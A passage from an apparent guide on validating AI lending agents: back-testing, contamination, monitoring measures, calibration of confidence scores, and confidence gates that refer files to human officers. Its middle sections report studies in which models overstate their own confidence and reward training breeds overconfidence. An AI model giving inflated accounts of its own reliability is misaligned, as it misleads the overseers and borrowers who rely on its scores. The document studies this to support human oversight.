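Banks normally avoid waiting for new loans' outcomes by back-testing a model on old loans whose outcomes they already know. This works for a conventional model because its developer controls the training data. Tiwari, for example, trained the CredWise model on loans made up to 2016 and tested it on loans from 2018. A language model's training text may contain the test loans, which researchers call contamination. It may also contain accounts of events that happened after the loans were made.

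Contamination is a serious concern for public datasets. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised many popular ones word for word. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues used a more sensitive test in *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025). They hid some of the values in a real record and asked the model to choose the right ones from five options, or showed it five records and asked which was real. If the model did significantly better than guessing, they counted the dataset as contaminated. They found that the credit card dataset Datta and Prahallad later used was contaminated for five of the six models they list results for.

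That threshold is low, because a model might beat guessing just by knowing which values are common. Silvestri and colleagues did not test Claude or measure how much prior exposure raises a model's scores. If Claude had seen the dataset, the exposure would most likely have helped it, so contamination can't easily explain why it ranked clients less accurately than the forest. Contamination is a bigger worry when a language model appears to win. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) re-examined Tabula-8B, a language model trained on tables. Its developers had reported that it beat XGBoost, but some of its best results came from datasets whose test records were also in its training data. On yes-or-no tasks, its median accuracy was only 2.5 percentage points above always choosing the more common answer.

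A bank can largely avoid contamination by testing on its own unpublished loan files, but the model's training text will still cover events that happened after the loans were made. The resulting error is called look-ahead bias, and most research on it concerns share prices. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a 2020 headline about a government loan to Kodak. The model's training text probably included both the announcement and reports of the jump in Kodak's share price, so the model could be repeating those reports instead of forecasting. In lending, a model assessing a restaurant's loan application from late 2019 has been trained on text about the pandemic that followed, which no loan officer could have known about at the time. Removing dates and company names helps, though a document can reveal its period in other ways. AlMarri and colleagues removed loan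 dates and addresses for a similar reason.

The cleanest solution is to use a model whose training text ends before the test period. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents a series of such models, with a cutoff for each year from 2013 to 2024. But they are tiny by current standards, at 1.3 billion parameters, and a bank would need to test the model it plans to use. That limits the test to loans made after that model's cutoff. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) notes that a model's knowledge can effectively end months before the date its vendor reports, so relying on the vendor's date may exclude some usable loans but is the safer choice.

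Li, Wang and Ma (2026) write in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* that, for share trading, long back-tests are misleading and the period after a model's training cutoff is too short for reliable conclusions. Lenders are in a worse position because a share price moves every day, while a loan takes months or years to go bad. If a model's training text ends in June and a bank wants to adopt it in December, the oldest loan the bank can use for a fair test is six months old.

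The bank could instead run the agent alongside its existing process, record the agent's recommendation for each application, and wait for the outcomes. This avoids contamination and look-ahead bias but brings back the delay.

### How many defaults a bank needs

Even after outcomes arrive, most lenders will have too few defaults to notice a moderate decline in an agent's ranking of borrowers. The formula for the standard error of an AUC, which measures how much it varies by chance, comes from Hanley and McNeil:

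standard error² = [A(1 − A) + (d − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (r − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (d × r)

Here A is the AUC, d is the number of defaulters, and r is the number of repayers. Q₁ is A / (2 − A), and Q₂ is 2A² / (1 + A).

Suppose 100 of the agent's loans defaulted, borrowers repaid the other 1,900, and the agent's AUC is 0.75. Then Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643, which gives a standard error of about 0.029 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.81.

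Suppose the agent's true AUC drops by 0.03, to 0.72, and the bank compares this first group of loans with a second group of the same size. The difference in AUC between the groups has a standard error of about 0.041, which is larger than the decline. A conventional significance test would detect the decline only about 11% of the time. The bank would need around 30,000 loans, including 1,500 defaults, in each group to detect it 80% of the time. The invented lender would not have that many loans, though a large card issuer might.

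The defaults are what matter. Adding another 5,700 repaid loans to the original 2,000 would reduce the standard error only from 0.0287 to 0.0284.

The delay in loan outcomes makes this harder. If the bank makes each group of 2,000 loans in one quarter and observes every loan for 12 months, it has the first result after 15 months and the second after 18. If the vendor retires the language model after a year, the bank will be measuring the decline of a model it no longer uses.

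Comparing the agent with a scorecard on the same loans is more sensitive than checking the agent alone, because an unusually good or bad group of borrowers affects both. The comparison can show that the agent ranks borrowers worse than the scorecard, but it can show that the agent has got worse over time only if the gap between them widens.

### What a bank can monitor sooner

Banks cannot wait 18 months to discover a problem, so they also need faster measures. Most of these check conformity, meaning agreement with documents, rules or earlier answers, and are weak evidence of whether borrowers will repay. The delays below are approximate.

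| Measure | Delay | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with policy | None | Conformity with the bank's rules |
| Fixed test files | Hours | Conformity with stored answers |
| Extraction accuracy | Days | Conformity with the applicant's documents |
| Override rate | Days | Agreement with loan officers |
| Input drift | Weeks | Change in the applicants or their documents |
| Early missed payments | About six months | Credit quality, in part |
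| Defaults | One to three years | Credit quality |

To measure extraction accuracy, staff manually enter the figures from a random sample of files and compare them with the agent's. If 6 of 200 files contain an error, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 6%. Banks should not assume that this rate will be low. *MortarBench* (2026) tests whether agents can check a mortgage applicant's claims against bank statements and other documents under the guidelines of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the companies that buy many US mortgages. General-purpose language models had low accuracy on this test before the benchmark's developers added a specialised agent.

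The bank can check every application for compliance with fixed policy rules. Ordinary code applies the 40% debt limit to the same figures the agent used and flags any case where the agent reached a different result. Where the policy calls for judgment, a second officer has to review a sample, and some disagreement is normal.

Weekly reruns of the fixed test files can reveal a vendor's unannounced update, and the bank can test single components in the same way. Tiwari wrote 28 questions about a lending policy and found that one search method returned the right section first for 26 of them, while an older keyword method did so for 20. If a weekly rerun of such a test fell from 26 to 20, staff would know to check the search step. The bank should regularly add recent files to the test set, since a set from two years ago will not contain this year's pay slip formats.

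Override rates are harder to interpret. If officers overrode 8% of the agent's recommendations in March and 3% in June, the agent may have improved or the officers may have stopped reading the files. The bank can eventually check whether an officer was right to approve an applicant the agent recommended refusing, but not whether an officer was right to refuse one the agent recommended approving, because that loan was never made.

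Input drift means that current applications differ from those the bank used in validation. A common measure is the population stability index. The bank sorts applicants into groups, compares each group's current share with its earlier share, and adds up the results:

index = sum of (current share − earlier share) × ln(current share / earlier share)

If self-employed applicants rise from 5% to 15% of the total, the index is about 0.12. By convention, a value above 0.1 deserves attention and one above 0.25 is a large change.

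Drift does not always mean that a model has become worse. In Tiwari's data, the index for borrowers' use of their available credit rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018, yet the AUC was almost the same in both years. The index also works only on things the bank can count. For an agent, these should include the types, formats and lengths of documents as well as income and debt, because a new pay slip layout could cause errors without changing any applicant's finances.

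The share of borrowers who fall 30 days behind within six months is the earliest of these measures to reflect credit quality. It includes some borrowers who only forgot a payment and will catch up, and it misses those who get into trouble later. It also leaves out refused applicants, as every measure based on repayment does.

How far a bank can rely on conformity depends on the agent's role. If an agent only extracts figures for a scorecard, the bank mainly needs those figures to be accurate and can judge credit quality by validating the scorecard. If the agent decides loans using its own judgment, it could score well on every conformity measure and still choose borrowers badly.

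The Federal Reserve suggests adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model when its results stay outside the bank's performance thresholds. A bank can refit its own scorecard to recent loans, but it usually has much less control over a rented language model. The bank can still rewrite the agent's instructions, limit the agent to simpler cases, or give the decision back to the scorecard and the loan officers.

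## How reliable an agent's own confidence scores are

In the invented case, the agent refuses the loan and states 92% confidence. A bank might use that number to choose which files an officer should check. This works only if the agent tends to state lower confidence when it is wrong, and the bank first has to decide what counts as wrong.

### What the 92% refers to

The number could describe at least three different events, and the bank would need different evidence to check each one.

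| The agent is 92% confident that | How the bank can check |
|---|---|
| It read the documents correctly | Staff enter the figures from the file by hand and compare them |
| It applied the policy correctly | Code applies the fixed rules; a second officer reviews points of judgment |
| The borrower would default | The bank makes the loan and waits |

An agent can be right about one of these and wrong about another. The misread pay slip from earlier sections hides one ground for refusal, but the refusal is still correct. An applicant correctly refused under the policy might also have repaid the loan. An officer who read 92% confidence in a refusal as a 92% chance of default would probably overestimate the risk several times over.

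If the agent reads 97% of files correctly and applies the policy correctly to 95% of those, it gets both steps right in about 92% of files. The bank will learn more if it instructs the agent to give a separate score for each extracted figure and each policy rule. The previous section covered probabilities of default, so the rest of this one covers reading files and applying policy.

### Three kinds of confidence score

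Stated confidence is the easiest confidence score to get. The language model is instructed to give a number with its answer, and it generates both as text. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that a model learns from its training text how people talk about being sure, but not how often those people are right. They work for a company that promotes an alternative to language models, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but some of the experiments below support it.

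Before writing each token (a word or word fragment), a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the answer has to be "approve" or "refuse", the bank can read off the probability of the word the model chose. For a longer answer, such as an income figure, software often averages the logarithms of the token probabilities. These numbers measure how likely the wording is given the text so far, so once the agent has written that debt payments exceed the limit, "refuse" is almost certain to follow, even if the agent misread the income.

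The third kind of score is agreement across repeated runs. The bank runs the same file several times and uses the share of runs that gave the most common answer as the score. For the borderline file in the earlier repeatability test, with 17 approvals and 3 refusals, the score would be 85%. With five runs, the score for a yes-or-no question can only be 60%, 80% or 100%.

A bank can get stated confidence from any vendor's model, but vendors often restrict access to token probabilities (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, *ConfidenceBench*, 2026). Kumar (*Beyond Logprobs*, 2026) did obtain them for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Any bank can rerun a file if it pays for the extra runs, but it may not be able to control how random they are. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 rejected the temperature setting on the service tested in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language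 Models* (2026). A bank that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can get all three scores.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Suppose staff have checked the agent's policy decisions on 1,000 files and sorted them by the confidence the agent stated.

| Stated confidence | Files | Correct decisions | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 510 | 85% |
| 85% | 300 | 240 | 80% |
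| 70% | 100 | 65 | 65% |

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of files in each group:

ECE = sum over groups of (files in group / all files) × |average confidence − share correct|

In this example, the agent's confidence is off by an average of 8 percentage points (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.08). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the result depends on how the tester draws the groups. If one group combined files on which the agent was overconfident with files on which it was underconfident, the errors would cancel out.

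The Brier score from the previous section can be calculated without sorting decisions into groups. Here the outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, so the squared error is 0.90 for a wrong decision at 95% confidence and 0.49 for a wrong one at 70%. The score is the average of these squared errors, so confident mistakes raise it most. The agent's Brier score on the 1,000 files is 0.154.

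Neither measure directly shows the scores' discrimination, meaning how well the bank could use them to tell wrong decisions from correct ones. The usual measure of this is again the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The agent's AUC is 0.58, not much better than the 0.5 of random guessing. Ninety of its 185 wrong decisions have the highest confidence score.

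An agent's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all between correct and wrong decisions. If the agent reported its overall accuracy, 81.5%, as its confidence on every file, its ECE would be exactly zero and its Brier score would improve slightly to 0.151. But its AUC would be 0.5, and the scores would not help the bank identify the 185 wrong decisions. A vendor may therefore truthfully advertise a well-calibrated agent whose scores are useless for selecting files, so banks should ask for measures of both calibration and discrimination.

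The number of files also limits what a bank can conclude. With 65 correct decisions out of 100, the true accuracy of the 70% group could plausibly be from 55% to 74%, so there is no good evidence that the agent is overconfident there. The plausible range for the 95% group is 82% to 88%, all below 95%, so the agent is overconfident in that group.

### Results on single questions and documents

Very small models can state very unreliable confidence scores. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Google's Gemma 3 4B 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of them and got 57% right. Its stated confidence had an AUC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for a score computed from the probabilities of the first token.

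Stated confidence was better calibrated than two other measures in a study of grading. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested seven downloadable models, with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, on students' answers to science questions. The models had to decide whether each answer met a point in the marking scheme, which is quite similar to deciding whether a loan file meets a policy condition. Stated confidence had an average expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.166, compared with 0.229 for agreement across five runs and 0.235 for token probabilities. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, did best, with an ECE of 0.100.

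But all three scores were poor at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC of stated confidence, averaged separately over the small and the large models on each dataset, ranged from 0.57 to 0.64. Token probabilities did about as well and agreement slightly worse. All five runs agreed in almost 90% of cases, but the models were wrong about a quarter of the time, so many errors must have been the same in every run.

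Two studies of financial documents are closer to the extractor role. Kumar had GPT-4o extract fields from real invoices, and it got about 27% of the fields wrong. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singaporean bank OCBC tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on invoices and advertising order forms.

| Score | AUC, Kumar | AUC, Jin and colleagues |
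|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.74 |
| Token probabilities | 0.71 | Not reported |
| Agreement across five runs | 0.74 | 0.54 to 0.73 |

In Kumar's test, agreement was the best calibrated of the three scores, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.075 against 0.163 for stated confidence. This reverses the ranking from the grading study, so a bank can't choose a score based on results from a different task. Jin and colleagues explain that agreement doesn't do better because many extraction errors are systematic, meaning the model returns the same wrong value each time. Both teams got much better results by training a separate model that also checks the document.

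### Frontier models in 2026

Larger and newer models generally do better, but not always. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores (lower is better), both 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Claude Opus 4.6 was, if anything, underconfident. But five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367, though it was one of the newest models tested. It is also cheap, so a bank might well consider it for processing many files.

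The most relevant test of frontier models is *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), in which six models worked as agents on a folder of invented financial documents, including credit memos and investment mandates. They used search and calculation tools to answer 41 questions, three times each. Even when the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 98.5% but was right 83% of the time. All 123 of its confidence scores were 90% or higher.

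Anthropic's Fable 5 did much better on the same files. It gave 97 answers with confidence of 90% or more. Their average confidence was 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. Its lower-scored answers were less accurate, with only 65% right among the 20 answers with confidence in the 80s. With irrelevant documents added to the folder, its most confident answers averaged 93.5% confidence, and 89% of them were right.

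These figures probably overstate the overconfidence somewhat. Sánchez later found that the grading software had rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the full folder had confidence scores of at least 80%, but this fell to about 50% after provisional regrading. With only 41 questions, the gap for any one model is also uncertain. The contrast between the two models is still large enough to matter, and it suggests that a lender should measure calibration before choosing a vendor.

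The gap between predicted and actual success was much larger in a mathematics test. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems that remained after checking, its average estimate was 62%, but it solved 10%, for an ECE of 0.513. Some of this gap comes from selection, because a model that picks the problems with its highest estimates will tend to pick those it has overestimated. Although the scores were far too high to use as probabilities, they were still useful for ranking. The AUC was 0.71, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated highest and 5 of the other 70.

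On an unfamiliar task, an agent's confidence scores may not even rank its correct answers above its wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on a question about authors' ages. For five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers.

Vendors' documentation is little help in judging how reliable an agent's confidence scores are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

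### Agents that work in several steps

An agent's confidence score should cover the whole task, including steps it has already finished. If each of six steps has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is about 89%. An agent that reports its confidence in only the last step will look overconfident about the lending decision.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable agents' confidence scores were on 100 difficult programming tasks. After one agent finished a task, a second agent using the same language model reviewed the work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

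| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Reviewers that saw only the task, before anyone attempted it, were slightly better at telling successes from failures than reviewers that saw a solution, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.64. The difference could be chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes reviewers too trusting. A well-written credit memo might have the same effect. Asking reviewers to look for faults instead of confirming that the solution was correct reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

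These agents failed most of their tasks, while a lending agent would presumably get most files right. Its confidence could then exceed its accuracy by less, so a bank should not expect gaps of 40 points between the two. The scores' weak ability to separate successes from failures is more worrying, because it does not follow from a high failure rate.

### No direct evidence on loan decisions

No published study appears to measure whether a language model's stated confidence in its loan decisions is calibrated. The closest is *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which tested five small models on underwriting decisions using 8,400 financial statement reports. It gives each model's average entropy and perplexity, two measures of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Neither measure shows whether decisions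 made with 92% confidence are right 92% of the time.

For now, a lender has to extrapolate from results on grading, invoices and financial research. These results suggest that stated confidence will be too high for most models and will only weakly distinguish right decisions from wrong ones. But they vary so much between models and tasks that a lender can get a good estimate only by testing the model on its own files.

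### Why models overstate their confidence

A model may have useful information about its own errors that it does not express. Cacioli trained a simple classifier to predict from Gemma's internal activity whether each answer was right. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.805, far above the 0.554 for the confidence Gemma stated in its text. A bank that rents its model cannot see this internal activity.

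Training is a likely reason for the poor calibration. After a language model has learned to predict text, its probabilities on multiple-choice questions are reasonably well calibrated, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. The developer then trains it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which makes calibration worse even as accuracy improves. Most tests also score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses will score higher than one that admits doubt.

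Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can contribute to overconfidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites research in which training models to imitate example answers tended to produce calibrated confidence, while training them for reward produced overconfidence. Rewarding an agent for finishing a task does not train it to state its confidence accurately.

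The reward can include confidence, however. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, gave an agent extra reward according to the Brier score:

reward = 1 − (confidence − outcome)²

If the agent's true chance of success is 80%, it scores an average of 0.84 by stating 80% and 0.80 by stating 100%. Its long-run average is highest when it states the true figure.

In a simulation of household tasks, this kind of training reduced the ECE of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making it less successful. On recorded shopping tasks, training on the task alone left the AUC at 0.56, and adding a reward for confidence raised it to between 0.82 and 0.88. Some of that gain may have come from simple clues, since the number of steps and the output length alone gave an AUC of 0.80.

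The trained agent was better at telling hard tasks from easy ones than at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. In lending, such an agent might learn to give low confidence scores to all self-employed applicants without identifying the one whose income it had misread.

Developers can get a similar effect without reinforcement learning. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on question-answering examples with a version of the Brier score. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 on new questions of the same kind, but only from 0.19 to 0.13 on school mathematics. Qwen2.5 7B did not improve on the mathematics. A bank with a downloadable model could train it on loan files this way, but would then have to validate it again as a new model.

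### Recalibrating on the bank's own files

Recalibration corrects the confidence score without changing the language model. In the 1,000-file example, the bank's software would replace 95% with 85%, 85% with 80% and 70% with 65%. If the scores take many different values, the bank can use Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy. Isotonic regression is more flexible and requires only that the corrected score never falls as the original rises. The bank should fit the correction on one set of files and test it on another, because any correction looks good on the files used to fit it.

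Recalibrating confidence scores can greatly reduce their expected calibration error (ECE). Kumar reduced the ECE of a separately trained model from 0.199 to 0.034 by applying isotonic regression to its output. Kaddour and colleagues reduced the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates from 0.42 to 0.01 with Platt scaling.

Recalibration does not improve discrimination. Kumar's AUC was 0.928 before the correction and 0.926 after it, and the correction could not raise GPT-5.2-Codex's AUC of 0.58. In the 1,000-file example, the Brier score improves from 0.154 to 0.147, but the AUC remains 0.58 because the files are still in the same order. For a model like GPT-5.6-sol, which put every answer in the top confidence range, recalibration would mostly turn "98%" into "83%". The lower figure is more accurate and would stop an officer from trusting the agent too much, but it would hardly help the officer choose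 which files to read.

A bank can also try to correct the agent's confidence scores through its instructions. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, had four models answer 50 practice questions, scored their confidence, and placed the results before each new question. Combined with an instruction to reason step by step, this reduced the average ECE from 0.311 to 0.130. The reasoning instruction alone reduced it to 0.166, so the practice results account for the smaller part of the improvement. OpenAI's o3-mini, initially the best calibrated of the four, improved only from 0.101 to 0.087.

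Failing at tasks does not always correct an agent's overconfidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models that had just failed half of their tasks still predicted success more than half the time. Warning an agent about the consequences of mistakes is also unlikely to help. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), stated confidence did not fall when the penalty for wrong answers rose.

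Recalibrating on labelled files is more dependable, but it takes many files. To estimate an accuracy of 85% to within 3 percentage points, a bank needs about 540 checked files with the same confidence score. Checking extracted income is quick, but for policy decisions that call for judgment, a second officer has to review each file, and the two officers may disagree about the right answer.

An overall correction can also be wrong for particular applicants. Suppose the 600 files with 95% confidence include 500 from salaried applicants, with 90% of decisions correct, and 100 from self-employed applicants, with 60% correct. The corrected score would be 85%, which matches the agent's accuracy across all 600 files but understates it for salaried applicants by 5 points and overstates it for self-employed applicants by 25. The bank can fit a separate correction for each group, but only if it has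 enough labelled files from each.

A correction applies only to the workflow that produced the scores. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* cautions that a vendor's update can change both the quality of a model's answers and its calibration. Suppose the old correction lowers a stated 95% to 85%. If a new version is right 95% of the time when it states 95%, the corrected score understates its accuracy. It is more dangerous if the new version is right only 70% of the time, because the corrected score then overstates its accuracy. The bank therefore needs to test the correction on newly labelled files after each model update and after any change to the instructions for reporting the score.

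## Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers

If officers checked every file, the agent would save the bank far less time. The usual compromise is a confidence gate, which lets the agent act alone when its confidence score is high and sends the other files to a person.

### How a confidence gate works

After the agent makes a decision on a loan file, the software attaches a confidence score to the decision. If the score reaches a threshold that the bank set in advance, such as 90%, the decision takes effect automatically. Otherwise, the file goes to a loan officer.

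Coverage is the share of files the agent handles automatically, and selective risk is the share of those files it gets wrong. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) explains that a stricter gate can lower selective risk, but the agent then handles fewer files.

In the previous section's example of 1,000 checked files, 600 had a stated confidence of 95% and would pass a 90% gate, so coverage is 60%. At that confidence, 30 of the 600 decisions (5%) should be wrong, but 90 (15%) are. This error rate is slightly lower than the agent's 18.5% across all files, but almost half of its 185 wrong decisions would still take effect without review. A higher threshold cannot help, because no file has a score above 95%. Recalibration would lower the 95% scores to 85%, and then no file would pass.

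The bank therefore has to validate the rule for referring cases as well as the agent. Validators cannot tell from the agent's overall accuracy how many errors will pass a given threshold without review, and the scores may be misleading. Validators also need to measure how many errors officers correct in the referred files and how many they introduce. Suppose officers correct 70 of the 95 wrong decisions in the 400 referred files but overturn 10 correct ones, leaving 35 wrong. Adding the 90 automatic errors brings the total to 125 wrong decisions for the 1,000 applicants.

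Before choosing a score, the bank can calculate the smallest share of files it would have to refer. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the formula:

minimum share referred = (agent's error rate − target) / (1 − target)

With an error rate of 18.5% and a target of 5%, the bank would have to refer at least about 14% of files to human reviewers. That minimum would be enough only if the agent had got every referred file wrong. In practice, the scores used to select files also flag some correct decisions, so the bank would have to refer many more.

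### Scores that make a gate useful

Filtering answers by a model's stated confidence can reduce errors, but often not by enough. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models about obscure facts and kept only the answers with the highest stated confidence. Keeping 56% of GPT-5 mini's answers reduced its error rate from 53% to 32%. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, keeping 71% reduced it from 44% to 33%. They also told the models to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. GPT-5 mini then answered only 29% of the questions and got 22% of those wrong, while Gemini still answered 70%. A bank that only instructs its agent to refer uncertain files would have little control over how many the agent refers.

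A bank can instead train a separate model to predict whether the agent is right. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, did this for Gemma 2 2B, a small downloadable model from Google. A language model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. They fitted a logistic regression to the 2,304 numbers at the end of each answer to predict whether the answer was correct. The regression is much like a scorecard, but it scores the language model's answers instead of loan applicants.

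They used about 88,000 questions to develop this estimator and 10,705 others to test it. Almost all came from SQuAD, a dataset that supplies a passage containing the answer with each question. The rest came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Software graded the answers against reference answers, and 81% of the test answers were correct.

They trained other estimators on only the text of the passage, question and answer, for use with language models whose internal numbers are not available. They also tested token probabilities, a second request asking Gemma to judge its own answer, and Laya, a small model built to answer yes-or-no questions with a probability. The table gives each score's AUC, where 0.5 is random guessing, and its coverage at different accuracy targets.

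| Score | AUC | Coverage at 90% accuracy | At 95% | At 97% | At 95%, unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on internal numbers | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% | 20.7% |
| Trained on text (random forest) | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Token probabilities | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% | 0.3% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemma judging its answer | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
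| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Stated confidence was among the best-calibrated scores, but it could not be used for this gate because it took only eight different values, and no threshold produced a group of answers that was 90% correct. The estimator trained on internal numbers was much less well calibrated at first, yet at the 95% target it handled 62% of the questions automatically. It also sent reviewers a higher share of wrong answers, 43% compared with 19% among all answers.

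The threshold that achieved this was 0.53, not 0.95, because the estimator's raw scores were too low. A bank should therefore set its threshold by measuring the accuracy of the files that pass. It should also check the threshold on new files. When Alves and Vermeersch chose a threshold for 97% accuracy on one of the text-based estimators, accuracy on held-out answers was only 94.2%.

The last column of the table shows results on six datasets that Alves and Vermeersch had not used for training. Gemma answered only 65% of these questions correctly, and even with a newly chosen threshold, the best estimator's coverage fell to about a third of its earlier level. Loan files differ from SQuAD at least as much as these datasets do, so a bank would have to train an estimator on its own files. Software can grade short factual answers, but staff would have to label most loan decisions. Alves and Vermeersch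 work for Egen AI, an AI consulting company that funded the study. Their results come from a single small model, and a larger model's stated confidence might be more useful.

The underwriting study from the previous section, *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions*, proposes letting its best model, Llama 3 8B, decide alone when its entropy is below 0.164 and its perplexity is below 47.824, and sending all other cases to experts. But the study does not report how many cases pass these thresholds or how many of those are wrong, so a lender cannot tell whether the thresholds are safe. The models are also old, dating from 2018 to 2024. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that a safe system has to control the rate of false answers among those it accepts, as well as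 rank answers by uncertainty.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold that worked on 1,000 files may have worked partly by luck. Statistical methods can account for this, but their guarantees differ.

Conformal risk control, the method used in *Pause and Reflect* (2026), limits the share of all files that the agent decides automatically and gets wrong. With n labelled files, the bank chooses the lowest threshold at which

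(automatic errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

In the 1,000-file example, a 90% threshold gives 91 / 1,001, or 9.1%, which meets a 10% target. An 80% threshold would let through 150 errors and miss the target. With the 90% threshold, the bank could truthfully report that it had kept automatic errors below 10%, although 15% of the 600 automatic decisions are wrong. The first figure is lower because its total includes the 400 referred files. *Pause and Reflect* notes that a gate referring every file would also satisfy the guarantee.

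Lenders will usually care more about the error rate among the files that pass. To control this, Kotte starts with the strictest threshold and works down. At each step, the bank takes the error rate among the labelled files that pass and adds a safety margin:

margin = √(ln(2 / δ) / (2 × files that pass))

Here δ is the maximum chance of a false assurance that the bank will tolerate. The bank stops when the total exceeds its target and uses the last threshold that met the target. For the 600 files and a δ of 10%, the margin is 5 percentage points, so the bank could support a claim of at most 20% errors, but not at most 15%. If it observed 2% errors and wanted to guarantee at most 5%, it would need about 1,660 labelled files above the threshold. Kotte also tests more complicated formulas that often need fewer files.

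Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, proved that an earlier method for setting the acceptance threshold could miss its target error rate even when all its assumptions about the data held. Lowering the threshold can raise or reduce the error rate among accepted cases, depending on which cases it adds. A method that searches every threshold and keeps the lowest acceptable one may therefore choose one that only looked acceptable by chance. Wang and colleagues instead start from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe and lower it by a limited amount.

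All these guarantees depend on future files resembling the labelled ones. The files must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling old and new files together would make no statistical difference. In the previous section's example, the agent was wrong on 10% of the passing files from salaried applicants and 40% of those from self-employed applicants. Self-employed applicants made up a sixth of the passing files. If an advertising campaign raised their share to half, the error rate would rise from 15% to 25% with the same agent and threshold. A new language model version or reworded instructions could also break the guarantee, just as they can undo a recalibration.

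Kotte tested this by setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another. In 14 of 16 transfers, the error rate exceeded the target. Adjusting the threshold after each result did not help with these abrupt changes, though it worked well when the data changed gradually. A monitor given the correct answer to every case did better because it approved none of the 16 gates. A lender would rarely have such complete feedback, since staff would have to check the files that the gate was meant to let them skip.

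### Approval before action and monitoring

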